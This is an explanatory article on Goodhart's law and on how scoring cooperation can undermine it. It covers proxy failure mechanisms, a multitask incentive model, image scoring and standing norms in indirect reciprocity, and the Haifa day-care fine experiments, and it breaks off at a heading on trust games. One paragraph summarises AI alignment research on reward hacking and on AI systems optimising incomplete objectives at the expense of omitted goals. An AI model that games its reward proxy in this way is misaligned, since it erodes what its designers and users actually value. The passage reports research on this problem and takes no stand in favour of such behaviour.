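# Goodhart's law in automated scoring: how targeting a measure of cooperation can destroy the cooperation

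## What Goodhart's law says, and what it means to measure cooperation

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people have something to gain or lose by it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the remark about monetary policy in 1975. People now apply it to exam results, citation counts, hospital statistics and scores of how well people cooperate.

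Suppose an office has a shared channel where employees post questions and colleagues answer them. For a year nobody pays attention to who answers. Then a manager checks the log and finds that the people who answer most are also the ones everyone names as helpful. The manager announces that the number of answers will count towards the annual bonus. Answers double within a month. Many are quick replies to questions the asker could have looked up. Two friends start posting questions for each other to answer. An engineer who used to spend whole afternoons helping a struggling colleague in person now spends them in the channel, because help given in person isn't logged.

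The count no longer identifies the helpful people, and people in the office may also be helping each other less than before. These are separate losses. The two friends distort the count but waste only a few minutes, while the engineer's move deprives a colleague of real help. The main difficulty in this subject is finding out whether the help itself has fallen, since the count is often the only record.

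### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

Three people usually get the credit for the idea, and they did not claim the same thing.

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976; a version was presented in 1974), the American psychologist Donald Campbell claimed that the more officials use any number to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure on people to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. He admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one anecdote, when managers at an employment office rated staff by the number of cases they handled, staff rushed the interviews and placed people badly. When managers rated them by the number of people placed, staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed the service.

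Goodhart's version came from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, and each tended to target the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns looked most extreme for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart joked that any steady pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it to control something. By Goodhart's own account, this was an offhand remark based on limited observation rather than deeper analysis.

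The correlation in Goodhart's law can fail without anyone cheating. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates this with wedding rings. Ring sales predict births a year or so later, and the link is genuine. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and have children anyway. Steele also compares Goodhart with the economist Robert Lucas, who argued at about the same time that relationships estimated under one policy cannot be used to predict the results of another. Steele finds Lucas less gloomy than Goodhart because Lucas offered a solution, which was to build people's reactions into the model. Strategic classification, the mathematical study of scoring rules applied to people who change their behaviour in response, uses the same approach.

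Goodhart also recalls that authorities that have set a target want to show they met it, so they may choose not to act when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the result. Popular versions of the law leave this out.

The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities. She adapted it from a sentence that Keith Hoskin had published a year earlier. Her version is narrower than Campbell's because it concerns only the usefulness of the measure. It could be true of a university that teaches exactly as well as it did before the audits, whereas Campbell's claim about distortion requires the teaching itself to have changed. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says that Campbell had the idea first and that Goodhart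 reached it independently.

Goodhart's law is not a law in the physicist's sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states more carefully that a positive correlation between a measure and a goal does not establish that maximising the measure will maximise the goal. Whether a measure becomes harmful when it is made a target depends on the measure, the choices open to people, and their surroundings.

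### Proxies, targets and cooperation

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. A target is a measure that somebody has tied to rewards, penalties or rankings. The number of answers in the office channel could serve as a proxy all year, but it became a target only when the manager announced the bonus.

Cooperation needs a more careful definition, because in ordinary speech the word can mean anything from good manners to obedience. Economists define it precisely using the public goods game. Four people each receive 10 tokens, and each privately decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. Each token put into the pot therefore becomes two, and each player receives half a token. The person who contributed it loses half a token, while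 the group as a whole gains one.

If all four put in everything, each gets 20. If nobody puts in anything, each keeps 10. If three put in everything and the fourth holds back, the three get 15 each and the fourth gets 25. Each person does better by holding back, whatever the others do, but if everyone holds back, they all end up with half of what they could have had. To cooperate, in this sense, is to give something up so that the group gains more than you lose. An index of cooperation is a number meant to track how much people help, trust or deal honestly with one another, or a count that depends on their doing so.

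The game also shows why anyone would want to score cooperation. Suppose the organiser pays a reward of 0.6 tokens for every token contributed. Each token put in now brings its owner 1.1 back, so players no longer earn more by holding back, and the dilemma is gone. With everyone contributing, the rewards cost 24 tokens and the group gains 40. The scheme works because the organiser counts the contributions themselves. Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone can measure cooperation so directly. Managers see messages and shopping sites collect star ratings, so they reward those instead.

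### How a score and helpfulness come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the paper's notation, G is the true goal (here, how helpful a person is) and M is the metric (here, the number of answers).

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form and involves no bad behaviour. The metric M is the goal G plus noise, so selecting people with a high M partly selects for noise. The month's top answerer is probably helpful, but probably also got a run of easy questions. If helpfulness and luck follow bell curves of the same width, the best guess is that someone who scores 10 above average is 5 more helpful than average and 5 luckier. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. It treats this form as the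 easiest to overcome, since standard statistics can correct for it. One can discount a high score by the right amount but still cannot tell which high scorers were lucky.

How bad this gets depends on how the errors in the scores are distributed. If the errors follow a bell curve, the top scorers are still better than average, but by less than their scores suggest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the problem can be much worse when a few scores are wildly wrong. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the very top scores. A prize for the ten highest scorers is more vulnerable to this problem than a modest pass mark.

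In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between the measure and the goal holds over the range where it was observed but fails at extreme values. For example, more answers mean more help when a person posts between 5 and 30 a week, but someone who posts 300 cannot be reading the questions. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The formula may always have been an approximation that happened to fit well in the ordinary range, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point.

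Causal Goodhart occurs when the person in charge intervenes to raise a metric, and the intervention breaks the relationship that made the metric informative. For example, colleagues take their questions to people they trust, so trusted people receive more questions. A manager who distributes questions evenly among everyone increases the number that less trusted people receive without making anyone more trustworthy.

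Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with goals of their own, like the two friends who post questions for each other. Sometimes such people exploit a metric even though nobody offered them a reward for it. In other cases the reward itself creates the motive. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cases cobra effects, after a story (possibly a legend) that the British authorities in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. In their formula for the cobra case, the person's new goal equals the old goal plus the regulator's metric.

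The mechanisms often occur together, but they differ in who is doing the optimising. In regressional and extremal Goodhart, the scorer only selects on the score, and the people being scored need not know it exists. Adversarial Goodhart requires them to know about the score and react to it. Better statistics will therefore help when a high score comes from a lucky month, but will do very little about friends who trade questions to raise their scores.

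### The multitask model

Economists have long studied agents who pursue the sum of an old goal and a metric. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer and a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer cannot see the effort, only a set of signals, some of them noisy, and some tasks produce no signal. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a rate for each unit of each signal, and chooses the efforts that best balance pay against the personal burden of working. In older models with a single task, the main drawback of a strong bonus was the risk it placed on the worker. With several tasks, a bonus also affects how the worker divides attention among them.

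Suppose the employer can count one task exactly and cannot count the other at all. The best rate to pay for the counted task is then

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more counted work, and B₂ is the value of a little more uncounted work. The C terms describe the worker's costs, and their ratio gives the amount of uncounted work that each extra unit of counted work displaces. The right bonus is therefore the value of the counted work minus the value of the uncounted work it displaces. This can be zero or negative even when the counted work is desirable and perfectly measured. If doing the counted work makes the uncounted work easier, the ratio changes sign and the formula gives a larger bonus than the counted work would justify alone, so the model is not an argument against scoring in general.

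Holmström and Milgrom use it to explain why contracts for home improvements so rarely reward punctuality, although late builders cause a lot of trouble. A homeowner can measure timely completion but has no good measure of courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without those, the best contract of this type pays a fixed wage and no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk. The proof assumes that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without any incentive, and will direct it wherever the employer asks. Holmström and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to teams. They think it "dangerous" to reward individual projects when people also spend time on joint work and nobody can tell who contributed what to it.

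A small example shows the sizes involved. A person has 10 hours to give to colleagues, and splits them between v hours of counted acts (answering in the channel) and h hours of uncounted help (sitting down with someone who is stuck). The value to the group is

4√v + 6√h, with v + h = 10

Because of the square roots, the first hour of either kind does more good than the tenth. With no score, a person who wants the best for the group divides the hours so that one more hour of either kind would do equal good. That happens when 2/√v = 3/√h, which gives v of about 3.1, h of about 6.9, and a group value of 22.8.

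Now the manager pays a bonus of 2 for each counted hour, in the same units as the value. The person still cares about the group as much as before, but now maximises 4√v + 6√h + 2v. The best split now satisfies 2/√v + 2 = 3/√h, and v rises to about 8.7. The table shows this case and some smaller bonuses.

| Bonus per counted hour | Counted hours (v) | Uncounted hours (h) | Value to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
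| 0 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 22.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 22.2 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 20.9 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 18.6 |

The count nearly triples while the group loses almost a fifth of the value. A small bonus does little damage because the first hours it moves were nearly as useful in either place.

Before the bonus, v was an excellent proxy. Suppose many people like this one differ only in how many hours they have to give. Each spends four thirteenths of that time on counted acts, and the value each brings to the group is exactly 13√v, so the manager could have calculated everyone's contribution from the count without error. After the bonus, the same formula gives about 38 for our person, when the true figure is 18.6, and no check of the old data would have revealed this problem.

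The example is somewhat biased against the bonus because it fixes the total at 10 hours, so the bonus cannot draw out any extra work, and because it starts from a person who was already doing the best thing for the group. If someone would otherwise have given nothing, a bonus that gets them to work 10 counted hours is worth 4√10, or about 12.6, to the group. The harm a score does therefore depends heavily on how much uncounted cooperation there was to lose, and usually nobody has measured that.

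Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, study the same failure because they also have to optimise proxies. Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot precisely specify a goal such as satisfying human preferences, so they train on a stand-in. Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmström and Milgrom's model directly to this setting in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) had earlier studied goals that the designer leaves out, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, always prefers more of each, and gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute indefinitely means lowering another indefinitely, and past some point the trade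 is no longer worthwhile. If the machine optimises without limit and nobody ever revises its objective, the person's wellbeing falls to or below any given level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the ten-hour example, the value can never drop below 12.6 because uncounted help cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the result no longer holds if the machine must leave the omitted attributes unchanged. The person can also avoid this outcome by updating the objective often enough, as long as the machine moves slowly and wastes nothing.

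### Three kinds of damage

The index may stop being informative about cooperation. In the example, this is the gap between 38 and 18.6, which can appear even if cooperation doesn't fall. The usual cause is gaming, which means raising one's score without doing more of what the score was meant to track. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes the American bank Wells Fargo, where branch managers stood to gain from selling additional products to existing customers. As the bank tightened its sales goals, some managers opened accounts in customers' names without telling them. The accounts earned the bank only about $2.6 million and cost customers an estimated $2.50 each, but the number of accounts was no longer evidence that customers wanted them. The bank paid $185 million in penalties and, in Holmström's view, lost far more in reputation.

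Effort diversion happens when people shift real effort from useful acts that aren't counted to ones that are. The 5.6 hours moved from h to v are an example. Every counted hour was really spent answering questions, so an auditor would find nothing wrong in the log, but the group is still worse off.

The remaining possibility is that people become less willing to cooperate at all. This is called crowding out when a price, a reward or monitoring causes it. The multitask model, at least in this form, can't represent crowding out because it treats the amount of work people do willingly as fixed. Experiments can test whether a fine or a reward reduces that amount. In the example, the person might come to see help as something the firm buys, and be willing to give only 7 hours instead of 10. Even if the person divided those 7 hours in the best possible way, the group would get 19.1.

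That is close to the 18.6 that diversion produced, and a manager who could observe the group's value directly would have trouble telling the two causes apart. When the manager abolishes the bonus, diverted hours go back to where they were most useful and the value returns to 22.8, but if a person has become less willing, the value stays at 19.1.

Each kind of damage requires different evidence. To show that an index is no longer informative, a researcher needs a second measure of the same thing with no reward attached, which is often available. Diversion is harder to show because it requires a record of the uncounted acts, which usually went uncounted because they were hard to record. To show crowding out, a researcher has to observe what people do where the score doesn't apply, either after its removal or in dealings it never covered.

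## Helping games: a score that penalises refusing to help a cheat

In the public goods game, an organiser could end the dilemma by paying players for every token they contributed, but most communities have no such organiser. People reward a helpful neighbour by helping in return and punish an unhelpful one by refusing, so the people who enforce the score also have their own scores to protect. Theorists study this arrangement with the helping game. Even in its simplest version, where everyone can count every act of help without error, scoring people by how often they help can stop them from helping.

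Each round pairs two random strangers from a large population, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor can help, which lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount b, or do nothing. The two will almost certainly never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour, but someone else who hears about it might. The biologist Richard Alexander used the term "indirect reciprocity" for this pattern of people helping those who have helped others.

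### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, gave every player a public score that starts at zero, rises by one whenever the player helps and falls by one whenever the player refuses. This reputation rule is called image scoring. Each player also has a threshold, and helps only recipients who score at least that much, so players with a very low threshold help everyone and those with a very high threshold help nobody. At the end of a generation, players leave offspring in proportion to their earnings. The offspring inherit the threshold but start with a score of zero.

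In one simulation, 100 players began with random thresholds. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1, and each player took part in about 2.5 encounters per generation. After 166 generations, every player had a threshold of 0, the strictest threshold that still lets newcomers get help. The cheats had died out, although few players met the same partner twice.

This success did not last when Nowak and Sigmund let a few offspring take up a random new threshold. Cooperation then came and went in endless cycles. Players who discriminate drive out those who never help. But when everybody helps, a player who helps indiscriminately earns as much as one who discriminates, so indiscriminate helpers can become common by chance. Cheats then return because too few players refuse to help them. When Nowak and Sigmund removed the indiscriminate helpers, cooperation lasted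 much longer.

Their equations also show that image scoring can resist cheats only if the chance of knowing a recipient's record is greater than c/b, which is one in ten in the example above. This condition is harder to meet in larger groups. In simulations where about ten onlookers saw each act, players with cooperative thresholds made up 90% of a population of 20, but only 18% of a population of 100.

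### The price of refusing a cheat

Nowak and Sigmund noticed that players who punish low scorers by refusing to help them lower their own scores. Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, later called the strategy paradoxical for this reason, and gave this as one reason why it fails.

Suppose b is 15 and c is 6, and a person's record shows only the last thing they did as a donor. One player in ten is a cheat who never helps. The others help anyone whose last act was good. If one of them meets a cheat, refusing to help saves 6 but leaves the player with a bad record until their next turn as a donor. If both roles are equally likely, the player will on average be a recipient once before then. Nine donors in ten would have helped someone with a good record, so the player loses an average of 0.9 × 15, or 13.5, by refusing, and does better by helping the cheat.

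If everyone who isn't a cheat reasons like this, they all help everybody. A helper who takes one turn in each role then earns 13.5 − 6 = 7.5, while a cheat earns 13.5. The cheats have more offspring, or more imitators, and become more common. The scores are still accurate, with high scores for helpers and low scores for cheats. But nobody acts on the low scores any more, so a good score brings no benefit and the helpers have no selfish reason to go on helping. When Nowak and Sigmund simulated players who looked only at their own score and ignored the recipient's, fewer than 0.1% of encounters ended in help.

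A player who helps a cheat to protect their own score gives real help, so this isn't gaming in the usual sense. But refusing to help a cheat also serves the group, because it keeps cheating unprofitable. Image scoring penalises this service, whereas the employer in the multitask model only failed to reward the uncounted work.

Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein made this objection formally in 2001. According to *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (Engelmann and Fischbacher, 2009), they showed that Nowak and Sigmund's result depended on starting with too few kinds of strategy. Players who help just enough to keep their own score up, regardless of who receives the help, can invade a population of discriminating players and take it over. Leimar and Hammerstein also assumed a more complicated population structure than Nowak and Sigmund did,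 so strategies are not the only difference between the two models.

### How one mistake spreads

Image scoring can fail even if nobody cheats. Suppose everyone is willing to help, but only helps recipients whose last act was good. Everyone agrees on who is good. Intended help fails at a rate e, perhaps because the donor forgets or falls ill. To keep the arithmetic simple, let everyone act as a donor once per round, and let g be the share of people with a good record. A donor can earn a good record only by meeting a good recipient, which has probability g, and then managing to help, which has probability 1 − e. So

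next g = (1 − e) × g

If everyone starts out good and e is 0.05, the good share is 95% after one round, about 36% after 20 rounds and 8% after 50. A person with a bad record can clear it by helping someone good, but in the meantime somebody else has probably refused to help that person and got a bad record for it. On average, refusals create as many bad records as people clear, and accidents keep adding more.

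By round 50 the records are almost useless for telling who is willing to help, because everyone is equally willing and 92% of them look bad. Donors act on the records, so help has also fallen to 8% of encounters. If nobody had used the score, it would have become just as misleading, but it would not have reduced help.

Now let refusing a bad recipient count as good. Donors who meet a bad recipient refuse and come away with a good record, so

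next g = (1 − e) × g + (1 − g) = 1 − e × g

Within a few rounds, g settles at 1/(1 + e), which is about 95%. Donors then help in about 90% of encounters. The only people with bad records are those whose help failed in the last round, and people who refuse to help them lose nothing.

The economist Robert Sugden had proposed a rule of this kind in 1986. Under a standing rule, refusing to help someone with a bad record does not count against the refuser. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, compared image scoring with standing in a model with errors. They found that image scoring could not support indirect reciprocity, while a population using a standing strategy could resist invasion. They also pointed out that a standing rule requires more information, because an observer needs to know why a donor refused as well as whether the donor helped.

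### The eight stable rules

In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa tested every rule of this general type to see which would work. They assumed that every person is either good or bad. An observer judging a donor may consider what the donor did, whether the recipient was good or bad, and whether the donor was good or bad beforehand. That gives eight possible situations, and a rule must label the donor good or bad in each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules for judging people. There are also 16 rules for deciding whom to help, which makes 4,096 combinations.

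Only eight of the rules for judging people can sustain cooperation. Theorists call them the leading eight, and image scoring is not one of them. Under all eight, it is good to help a good person and bad to refuse one, and a good person who refuses a bad one stays good. The rules differ on whether it is good for a good person or a bad person to help a bad one, and on how to judge a bad person who refuses another bad person.

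This result depends on Ohtsuki and Iwasa's strong assumption that everyone always holds the same opinion of any given person, as if a central authority judged each act and the whole population adopted its verdict. The authority may make mistakes, but everyone then believes them. Sigmund adds that "stable" here means only that nobody can gain by acting differently while the whole population judges by the same rule. A minority who judge by another rule might still spread.

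### When observers disagree

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) models players who each keep a private list of who is good and who is bad. The main simulation had 50 players. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Bystanders had a 90% chance of seeing each act, and anyone who saw it had a 5% chance of misreading it. Players could choose among three strategies: one of the leading eight rules, helping everyone, and helping no one. They tended to copy others who earned more.

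The table shows how each rule judges the three disputed situations and how much of the time players used it.

| Rule | Good person helps a bad one | Bad person helps a bad one | Bad person refuses a bad one | Share of time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | good | good | bad | 30.0% |
| L2 (consistent standing) | bad | good | bad | 89.1% |
| L3 (simple standing) | good | good | good | 0.5% |
| L4 | good | bad | good | 0.1% |
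| L5 | bad | good | good | 0.5% |
| L6 (stern judging) | bad | bad | good | 0.0% |
| L7 (staying) | good | bad | bad | 24.4% |
| L8 (judging) | bad | bad | bad | 50.0% |

The figure for L8 is misleading, because players who use it come to regard everybody as bad and never help. Only L1, L2 and L7 supported any cooperation. Even under L2, the most successful, the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%.

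Disagreements spread much as accidents do under image scoring. A donor misreads one act and decides a helpful person is bad. When the two meet, the donor refuses to help and believes the refusal is justified. The onlookers still think the recipient is good, so they mark the donor as bad. People who missed the refusal keep helping the donor, which may look wrong to those who saw it.

L3 to L6 have an additional problem because they count it as good when one bad person refuses to help another, so cheats can earn good records by refusing each other. When Hilbe and colleagues made a third of the population cheats, players using these four rules considered between 31% and 50% of the cheats good.

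Sigmund's equations show how much a standing rule loses when opinions are private and few people see each act, so that one person's opinion tells you little about another's. Under simple standing, the chance that one person considers another good is then 1/(1 + √e), where e is the rate of mistakes. With e at 0.05, this is about 82%, compared with 95% when everyone agrees. Under stern judging it is 50%, however rare mistakes are, so donors in effect help at random. Two people who disagree about a recipient always disagree about the donor under stern judging, but under simple standing they do so only if the donor refuses to help.

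Theorists have disputed how badly simple standing performs. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) cites a mathematical analysis showing that it can be stable even when opinions are private, which seems to conflict with the 0.5% in the table. *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) explains that both findings can be true, because simple standing can persist once it is common but hardly ever becomes common in a population of cheats.

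### Later repairs

One approach keeps image scoring but makes the record less sensitive. Tanabe, Suzuki and Masuda (2012), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Trinary Reputations*, gave people three levels of reputation instead of two, and found that image scoring could then sustain cooperation without special conditions. A refusal may move a person from the top level to the middle, where some donors still help them. Sigmund describes a similar scheme by Ulrich Berger, which samples two past acts and tolerates a single refusal. Under either scheme, people with good records can occasionally refuse to help a cheat and still receive help, and observers don't need to know why they refused.

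Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, found that forgiveness, another possible remedy, mostly fails with the leading eight. They simulated equal numbers of L1 players, indiscriminate helpers and cheats, with a 5% error rate. L1 players considered one another bad 11.6% of the time. When they randomly forgave 5% of bad acts, this rose to 12.5%, and the share of cheats with good records rose from 7.5% to 13.9%. Forgiving someone whom others still condemn creates a new disagreement. Occasionally helping a player they considered bad did less harm, and L1 players then considered one another bad slightly less often than without any generosity, 10.9% of the time instead of 11.6%.

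Murase and Hilbe used a supercomputer to look for better rules. Earlier simulations had usually pitted one rule against only two others, always helping and never helping. Murase and Hilbe let all 2,080 distinct rules of the leading-eight type compete, which took about 550 million simulations of a million encounters each. In a single mixed population, cooperation stayed below 20%. They then divided the population into many groups. People dealt only with their own group but occasionally copied someone from another. Cooperation became nearly complete over a wide range of costs and error rates. A few groups of cheats survived, and their presence stopped indiscriminate helpers from taking over everywhere else.

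The most successful rule in the divided population was L1, which is close to image scoring. Under L1, helping always earns approval, and refusing earns disapproval unless a good person refuses a bad one. L1 works despite disagreement because observers who differ about a recipient still agree that a good donor who helped did well. This makes it a more practical remedy than stern judging, though it needed the group structure to succeed.

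A community can also keep the rule and bring people's opinions into line. Murase and Hilbe list several ways to do this: gossip, empathy (judging a donor from the donor's point of view) and institutions that publish a shared verdict. They note that in one model where people share opinions within gossip groups, stern judging does best. The best rule therefore depends on how well informed people are, and a community that adopts a strict rule without a reliable way to share information may end up worse off than under a lenient one.

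Richer rules can also be harder to follow. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, put a learning program into populations that already used simple standing or stern judging. With standard learning methods, the program treated every recipient alike, because a donor's choice affects its own rewards only through many other players' opinions. A new method that traced these effects step by step learned to discriminate between recipients, and reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. The other players' behaviour was fixed, so the result doesn't show that either rule is more stable, but it does suggest that someone who learns only from rewards may struggle to work out a standing rule.

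### What people do in the laboratory

*Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000) reports one of the first helping games played for real money. Eight groups of ten Swiss students played under pseudonyms. Giving cost the donor 2 francs and was worth 4 to the recipient, and donors could see all of the recipient's earlier choices. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had higher scores on average than those who got nothing. Reputation clearly affected giving, but a standing rule would have predicted much the same result.

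Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, designed a game to distinguish image scoring from a standing rule. In each of 23 groups of seven, they secretly told one person to refuse to help every time. Players using either rule should refuse to help this person, but image scoring then penalises those who refused, while a standing rule excuses them. Over 16 rounds, other players penalised these refusers almost as often as image scoring predicted, and much more often than a standing rule would.

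The players seem to have expected this. Those who refused to help the constant refuser made up for it by being more generous to everyone else, which would have been unnecessary if they thought others would excuse them. The flaw in image scoring thus did less damage here than the theory suggests, because players who refused the cheat could restore their scores by helping others.

In 12 of the groups, donors also saw information about the people whom the recipient had previously helped or refused. In the other 11, they saw only the recipient's own choices. If people wanted to use a standing rule and merely lacked the facts, the extra information should have changed their behaviour, but it had no obvious effect. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, thinks this was probably because everyone had watched all the earlier rounds. The comparison is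 therefore a weak test of whether the extra information mattered. Still, players in both conditions had seen enough to recognise a justified refusal, and they generally penalised it.

Milinski and colleagues suggest that a standing rule may demand too much working memory. To decide whether a refusal was justified, you need to know the recipient's record at the time, which may itself depend on whether an earlier refusal was justified. Missing just one of these earlier decisions can make it impossible to tell. A running total is much easier to use. Someone with a score of 15 is probably helpful even if you missed a few of their acts. Sigmund points out that eBay's ratings were similarly simple, because they ignored the reputation of the customer who gave the rating.

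Some people do seem to use richer rules. Hilbe and colleagues cite experiments in which some people always helped, some never did, and others followed more sophisticated strategies. Murase and Hilbe mention a recent experiment in which people usually approved of someone who helped a bad group member. This approval fits L1 better than stern judging, although they say that similar experiments with infants give conflicting results.

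Engelmann and Fischbacher measured how much of the help came from people protecting their scores. In each of five sessions, 16 people played 80 rounds in which a donor could give up 6 points to give another player 15. Every player had a public score for half of the rounds and a private one for the other half. The public score showed only how often the player had helped in their last five turns as a donor, so nobody could tell whether a refusal had been justified.

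When the recipient had a public score, making the donor's own score public doubled the rate of helping, from 37% to 74%. It also made donors' decisions depend less on the recipient's score. About 15% of players seemed to help only to build a score and ignored the recipient's record. They earned more than the others, as Leimar and Hammerstein's argument predicts. Over 80 rounds, the gain in helping was much larger than any harm from weaker policing, but the experiment was too short to show whether the better-paid strategy would eventually spread.

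Scores have done worse in larger groups. In *Groups and scores*, Duca and Nax (2018) tested several scoring rules in public goods games, and cooperation declined steadily under every rule. One likely difficulty is that players can't withhold a contribution from a cheat without withholding it from everyone else.

Milinski reviews an experiment that avoided this problem by alternating rounds of a public goods game with rounds of a helping game. Players kept the same pseudonym in both, and those who hadn't contributed to the common pot received help less often in the next round. This kept contributions high for 16 rounds. When the experimenters announced that there would be no more helping rounds, contributions collapsed.

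## Fines and monitoring in experiments: when a price replaces goodwill

When an incentive ends, its effect may end too, as happened with reputation in the alternating games. But an incentive may also crowd out goodwill and leave people less cooperative than they were at the start. Researchers recorded how parents at day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, behaved before, during and after a fine.

### The Haifa day-care centres

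The centres closed at four in the afternoon. If a parent came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. The contract gave the opening hours but did not mention lateness. Parents rarely came after half past four.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private day-care centres for 20 weeks. For the first four weeks they only counted late arrivals. Then six centres, chosen at random, posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late to collect their children, while the other four served as a control group with no fine. Ten shekels was about $2.70, at a time when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and the fine for illegal parking was 75. The centres added the fines to the monthly bill, and the money went to the owner, not to the teacher who waited. At the start of week 17 the six centres cancelled the fine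 without explanation.

The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–12, fine in force | 17.6 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 13–16, fine in force | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

In the first week of the fine, late arrivals across the six centres fell from 47 to 39. Over the next four weeks they rose to 68, 85, 103 and 121. Lateness went up at all six centres. The centres had about 200 children in total, so parents went from being late for roughly one pick-up in 20 to about one in nine.

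The centres already wrote down the names of late parents before the fine, so the count seems to have stayed accurate, and the change was in how often parents kept teachers waiting. Gneezy and Rustichini did not report how many minutes late parents were, so the total burden on the teachers is unknown. Four weeks is also a short time to look for a recovery, although parents had taken only about that long to get used to coming late.

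The economist Ariel Rubinstein found the result hard to believe. *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes his complaint that behavioural economists accept "sexy" results without enough criticism. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment with some changes Rubinstein had suggested, including getting the managers' consent for him to telephone them about the study. Six centres again had a 10-shekel fine and four had none, this time for 18 weeks. Lateness rose under the fine and rose further after its removal. Records for each family showed that those who had been late most often at the start increased their lateness most.

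That is a replication by the same team. In online surveys, however, people who read about such a day-care centre expect to be late less often under a fine and to go back to their old habits when it ends. These surveys are weak evidence against the field results, because people may not foresee how a fine would change their behaviour, but the surveys do suggest that not everyone should expect the Haifa pattern.

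### Goodwill or fear?

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say that their data cannot decide between them.

In the first explanation, the parents had seen the teacher who waited as generous and thought they should not abuse the teacher's patience. The fine turned the extra time into a service with a price, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they find convenient. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They concede that needing a separate norm for each fact is not ideal.

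The second explanation doesn't require goodwill. Because the contract didn't mention lateness, parents could not know what would happen if they were late too often. A strict owner might exclude their child, while a mild one would at most charge a small sum. Even purely selfish parents would therefore limit their lateness in case the owner was strict. A 10-shekel fine shows them that the owner is mild. They can then test the limits week by week, and they still know the owner is mild after the fine is removed. This fits both the gradual rise in lateness and its failure to fall once the fine ended.

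If the second explanation is right, Haifa is not a case of crowding out, because the parents had been acting out of fear rather than consideration, and the fine removed only that fear.

Experimenters could separate the two explanations by writing exclusion for repeated lateness into every contract before introducing a fine. People would then learn nothing new from the fine about the worst penalty, so a rise in lateness would favour the price explanation. Experimenters could also change who receives the money, because a payment looks like a purchase if it goes to the injured party but like a punishment if it goes to an outsider.

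Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup used the second method in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (2019). Participants accepted payment in advance for a tedious task. Anyone who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Contracts specified no fine, a low fine or a fine proportional to the extra work, and any fine went to the partner. Average performance was the same under all three, but the fines made selfish participants more reliable and made participants who generally cared about others less reliable. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, the participants who cared about others kept their contracts more often than with no fine. This is good evidence that people can treat a fine as a price, but it doesn't show that the Haifa parents did, particularly as the teachers who waited for them received none of the money.

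### Threats in trust games

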